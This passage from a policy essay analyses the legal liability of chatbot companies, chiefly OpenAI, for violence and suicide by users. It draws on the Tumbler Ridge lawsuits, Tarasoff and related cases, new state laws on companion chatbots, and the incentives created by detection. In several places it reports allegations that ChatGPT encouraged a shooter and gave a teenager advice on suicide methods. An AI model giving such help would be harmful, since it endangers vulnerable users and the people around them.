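If reviewers did urge a referral, this would show that OpenAI had a warning from its own staff, but not that refusing was unreasonable. The court would also need to know how many other accounts the same people wanted to refer and what became of those users, because reviewers who recommended hundreds of referrals a month would sometimes be right by chance.

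### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. O'Leary added that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would have referred the account under the new ones.

O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so at least part of it apparently came before the shooting. It is unclear from the apology whether anyone applied the new criteria to old cases. When a hospital lowers its threshold for calling the emergency team, the new threshold applies to every patient on the ward within hours, because nurses keep taking readings. But a banned account produces no new readings, so the old decision stands unless someone reopens the file, even though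 the user may be just as dangerous.

Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon asked Altman to reassess every message flagged in the past year for referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The request was sensible for the most serious cases, but reviewing every flag could mean rereading a very large number of private conversations to find a few that matter. OpenAI could therefore reasonably start with accounts it had banned for violence.

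In a motion of 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. The company argues that it has no duty to warn the police of impending violence and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The constitutional argument fits the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter better than it fits the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also cites over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and more than 500 replies that advised the shooter to get professional help. A jury could take those numbers as proof that OpenAI was careful or as proof that its software had repeatedly detected a problem.

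The company has argued separately that the cases belong in Canada. In a motion quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, it says that the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little. The factors the company lists also affect whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. To win damages, the plaintiffs must show that the police would probably have acted on a report in June 2025, and that their action would still have made a difference eight months later.

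### How far a therapist's duty fits a chatbot company

One of the plaintiffs, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California decision about a murder in Berkeley. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill a woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

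In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who conclude that a patient poses a serious danger to someone, or who should have concluded this by the standards of their profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

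The psychologist had told the police, which is what the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done, and the court still let the family's claim go ahead. A California statute now protects therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. If courts applied the same duty to chatbot companies, telling the police alone might not satisfy it, and the company would often have no way to find the victim.

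The relationship between the parties is the weakest part of the analogy. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) helps the company. In that case, the same court refused to hold pastors responsible for the suicide of a young man they had counselled, and declined to place a therapist's duties on non-therapists who give advice. But a duty can exist without a licence. In 2018, the court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. OpenAI, however, had no relationship with the people in Tumbler Ridge, whereas the university had one with the victim.

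There must also be an *identifiable victim*. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill some child in the neighbourhood, and killed one within a day of his release. The court found no duty to warn because the threat could have referred to any child there. A threat against one school would fall somewhere between *Thompson* and *Tarasoff*. The shooter's chats may show whether she named the school. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file complaints that quote the chats with only narrow redactions, but the parties can still argue about the complete logs.

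A different suit fits this requirement better. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman, Jane Doe, who says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after a flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and restored it the next day after human review. She also says his chats named the people he was targeting and that she reported him herself. If so, OpenAI did not have to work out who was in danger.

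*Professional judgement* is harder to transfer. In Tarasoff, psychiatrists told the court that they could not reliably predict violence. The court replied that it required only the skill that members of the profession ordinarily have. Reviewers of chatbot conversations have no such shared standard, so a court would have to judge OpenAI's criteria without knowing what a competent company does. If the reviewers correctly followed a bad rule, the fault would lie with the rule.

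Finally, a therapist has some *control* over a patient, for example by starting the process for involuntary treatment. OpenAI could close a user's account, which would stop them from getting more help from ChatGPT but wouldn't remove a gun from their house. The company could also no longer monitor the user, just as a hospital could no longer monitor a patient it discharged for having a NEWS2 score of 7.

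Even for therapists, it isn't clear that the duty to warn saves lives. A dissenting judge in Tarasoff warned that patients would stop confiding and dangerous people would go untreated. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states that adopted a mandatory duty to warn at different times, and estimated that it raised homicides by about 5%. States differ in many other ways, so the estimate is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

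### The suicide lawsuits

California has combined many of the suits in its state courts over suicide and other harms into one coordinated proceeding, so that a single judge can handle their shared questions. The best-known suit comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did nothing to stop him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

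The parents support their case by counting what the software detected, while the company defends itself by counting what the chatbot in the same product advised. Neither count shows what a reasonable company would have done after repeated flags.

Older California cases offer the Raines little support if their only complaint is that nobody warned them. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeals court refused to extend the duty to warn to a psychiatrist who had not told a young woman's parents that she might kill herself. The court thought confidentiality mattered more than warning the parents when the patient was the only person in danger. However, the Raines mainly claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and gave their son advice on suicide methods.

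OpenAI launched parental notifications a month after the Raines sued, and the family might use them as evidence that a safer design was possible. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove fault, because that could discourage defendants from making them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, California's supreme court allowed such evidence in claims that a product was defective. The court did not believe that a manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, to avoid helping one plaintiff.

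Some cases are proceeding in both state and federal court. Courthouse News reports that a man murdered his 83-year-old mother after long conversations with ChatGPT, and that a federal judge let one estate's claims proceed alongside a state case over the killing. The two courts could reach different conclusions about the same chats. None of these suits has yet produced a verdict on whether a company must act on its own flags.

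### Why detection can increase liability

In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the shooter's account. If OpenAI had never screened the account, the plaintiffs could not cite the flag or dispute the reviewers' opinions.

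To illustrate the incentive, suppose two companies each have 10 users who will attack someone unless the police hear about them. The first company has a trigger that flags 8 of them, and its reviewers refer 5 of those to the police, who prevent their attacks. The second company has no trigger. Suppose also that juries award $20 million for each attack when the company knew about the attacker and $1 million when it did not.

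| | Attacks | Company knew | Total damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a trigger** | 5 | 3 | $62 million |
| **Without a trigger** | 10 | 0 | $10 million |

The first company prevents half of the attacks but pays six times as much as the second. If x is the award, in millions, when a company did not know, the first company pays 60 + 2x and the second pays 10x. Looking therefore costs less than not looking only when x is above 7.5. Courts can correct the incentive without treating both failures alike, as long as a company that chose not to look also pays a substantial amount. Tarasoff offers some support for this, since it covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised as well as those the therapist did.

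American courts and Congress have already faced the question of whether screening users' posts makes a service more liable for them. In 1995, a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it screened what users wrote. A rival that did not screen had won a similar case four years earlier. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects services whether or not they remove harmful material. It is disputed whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes, and the law does not set rules for when to call the police.

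Hospitals have narrower protection. Under a 2005 federal law, they can send analyses of their errors to a patient safety organisation, and plaintiffs generally can't use those analyses in court. Plaintiffs can still use the patient's chart and other original records. A similar rule for AI companies could protect a study of missed cases while keeping the flags and chats available to the families. Without such a rule, a company's lawyers have a reason to advise against random checks of unflagged conversations, which would show how many users a trigger misses.

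A company that keeps looking has the opposite temptation, which is to report nearly everyone. Let K be the cost to the company of failing to report a real attacker, W the cost of a mistaken report, and p the chance that a user is dangerous. Reporting is cheaper for the company when

p > W / (W + K)

This rule has the same form as the earlier one for when an alert does more good than harm, but it uses the company's own costs. If K is $20 million and W is $2,000, the company should report anyone with a risk above 0.01%, or about one real attacker for every 10,000 reports at that level. The threshold was 33% with the earlier invented values for the good and harm of a police visit. The company's threshold is much lower because it bears so little of the harm done to the wrong person. California law generally protects people who report others to the police unless they know the report is false or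 recklessly ignore the truth.

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images when they learn of them, but not to search for them. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of reports overwhelmed police, who often could not tell which ones to investigate first. Mass reports of threats would probably be even less useful, because software can match a known image exactly, whereas threats have to be interpreted. OpenAI makes about 15 referrals a week, which is far too few to overwhelm police.

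### What the new laws reward

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Keep and publish a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts |
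| **Response to the user** | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service |
| **Regular figures** | Yearly number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | None |
| **Who can sue** | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |

Neither California's law nor New York's requires a company to tell a parent, a friend or the police. A company complies with both mainly by having a trigger. It could comply with the published parts of California's law while missing most users in crisis, and it could raise the one number it must report by showing a helpline whenever a user sounded sad. California's law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which regulators could read as requiring error rates, but it sets no minimum sensitivity. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard gives the attorney general more discretion to examine whether a system works.

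California lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and the new duties add to existing law instead of replacing it. A company with a published protocol can therefore still lose a negligence case. This is useful because if compliance were a complete defence, the protocol would become the kind of legal shield that critics of alerts fear.

In Canada, the debate is about reports to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that ministers threatened a new law after the shooting, while experts urged caution about surveillance. Owen and Hayes's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* proposes bringing consumer chatbots under a revised version of that planned law. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objects that restricting who may use a chatbot would not settle what a company must do when its software detects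 alarming behaviour from a user of any age.

That objection is right, but a duty to report would, on its own, reward the company for sending more reports. A better law would also require the company to publish how many referrals the police found justified and an independent estimate of the cases it missed. It could also require a written reason for each serious case that reviewers decide not to refer. Such a record would have been valuable in Tumbler Ridge, where the two sides disagree about who made the decision.

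### Notifications to parents and friends

The claim that alerts shift blame is more plausible for chatbot companies than for hospitals, because the people who receive a chatbot company's alerts don't work for it. A hospital has to pay for its nurse's mistake even if it blames the nurse, whereas OpenAI is not responsible for what a parent does after receiving a notification.

California law would let the company use its notification to a parent in court. A jury can divide fault among everyone who contributed to a death, and each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for grief and similar losses. Suppose a jury values those losses at $10 million and puts 30% of the fault on a father who read a notification about his teenager and went back to sleep, and the rest on the company. The company then pays $7 million. The notification might also have saved the teenager, so the reduction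 in damages doesn't show that the company sent it for legal reasons. But the company benefits even if the notification was too vague for the father to do much with it.

Parents can also face criminal charges. In November 2021, staff at a high school in Oxford, Michigan, called in Ethan Crumbley's parents over his drawing of a gun and a bleeding figure. They did not take him home, and hours later he shot and killed four students. Juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter in 2024, and the meeting was part of the evidence against them. An appeals court held that the school's staff were immune from lawsuits.

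The school was protected by a government immunity law, not by having told the parents. The parents had also bought their son the gun and failed to secure it. Still, the case shows how much a warning can matter to its recipient. A parent who leaves a gun unlocked after hearing that OpenAI has banned their teenager for violent activity is in a much worse legal position than one who was never told.

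A friend named as a trusted contact faces less legal risk, since American law rarely requires anyone to rescue another adult. The burden is mostly emotional. Someone who misses a message during a night shift may feel responsible for years, even if no court would hold them liable. Contacts accept the role in advance, which makes the arrangement fairer, but they may not realise that they could be the only person outside the company who knows the user may be at risk.

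Disclosure to the wrong person can do lasting harm. A teenager may be in despair because a parent is violent, or because the parent would reject a gay child. Even without a transcript, a notification gives that parent a place to start asking questions, and OpenAI can't take it back. American privacy law for medical records generally does not apply to a consumer chatbot, so the user may have fewer remedies than a patient whose therapist broke confidentiality. A report to the police can do much worse than embarrass the user, as it did for the man in Brazil who spent 54 days in custody.

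These harms are much less likely than a death to lead to a large lawsuit. Companies that respond only to legal risk will therefore tend to notify too often, and the users they expose will mostly bear the consequences themselves.

### Telling a protective system from a defensive one

A company's motives are hard to prove, and the same trigger can protect both the user and the company. Outsiders can still look at choices that burden the company and help only the user.

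What a company does after alerting a user's contact can show whether the alert is meant to protect the user or the company. If the contact doesn't answer, a company that wants the user to be safe tries someone else, whereas a legal defence requires only a record that the message was delivered. OpenAI's published description of Trusted Contact doesn't include trying someone else. The terms that a contact accepts can also show whom the alert is meant to protect, because a clause making the contact responsible for the outcome protects only the company.

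How a company changes a threshold is another sign of whether it is trying to protect people or itself. A protective company reviews serious old cases under the better rule and explains the change with evidence about errors, while a defensive one changes the rule after a lawsuit and applies it only from then on. OpenAI has promised Canada that it will periodically assess the thresholds its software uses to detect violence. Publishing the results would show whether it acts on what it finds.

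Court filings may be the most revealing evidence. Any defendant will cite how many times its chatbot recommended help. A company confident in its system could also report how often those recommendations led someone to seek help and how many dangerous users the system failed to flag. If OpenAI ever argues that a parent is to blame because they received a notification, outsiders should ask when it arrived, what it contained, and whether the company had reason to think the parent could act on it.
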